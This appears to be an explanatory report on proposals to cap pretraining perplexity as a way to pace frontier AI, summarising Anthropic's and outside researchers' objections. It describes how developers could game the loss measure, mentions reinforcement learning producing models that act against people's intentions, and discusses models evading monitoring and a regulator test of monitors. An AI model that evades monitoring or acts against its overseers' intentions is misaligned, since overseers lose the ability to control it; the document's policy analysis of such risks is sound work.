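Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes these drawbacks in detail.

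Kaplan mainly objects that perplexity reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which it practises solving problems and receives feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) supports the objection, noting that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

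Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, because a developer could make a model's loss worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. For a subtler example, suppose a developer changes a model with a perplexity of 2 so that it gives one in every 100 correct tokens a probability of one in a million instead of one in two. Its perplexity rises to about 2.28, although it predicts the other 99 just as well. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training data and code, but they would need full access to both.

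The third drawback is that such a limit could increase the risk of losing control, which it is meant to reduce. Developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. A company could then use all those improvements at once if it broke the limit or the limit ended. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal because it would slow development and developers could improve the standard later. They also want a limit on new training methods and a third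 party to judge compliance.

Perplexity is also difficult to use as a measure of how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token. No level of perplexity therefore obviously corresponds to human ability, and a given fall in perplexity doesn't show how much harder a model has become to control.

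Perplexity also doesn't measure safeguards. Two developers' models could have the same score even if one developer's monitoring caught almost every violation and the other had hardly any monitoring. Altman and Brockman partly address this by making the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Kaplan would go further and track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is probably the closest of these to the risk of losing control, and outsiders could test it directly. For example, a regulator could hide 1,000 violations in a developer's records and forbid the next, more capable model until the monitors caught at least 999 of them.
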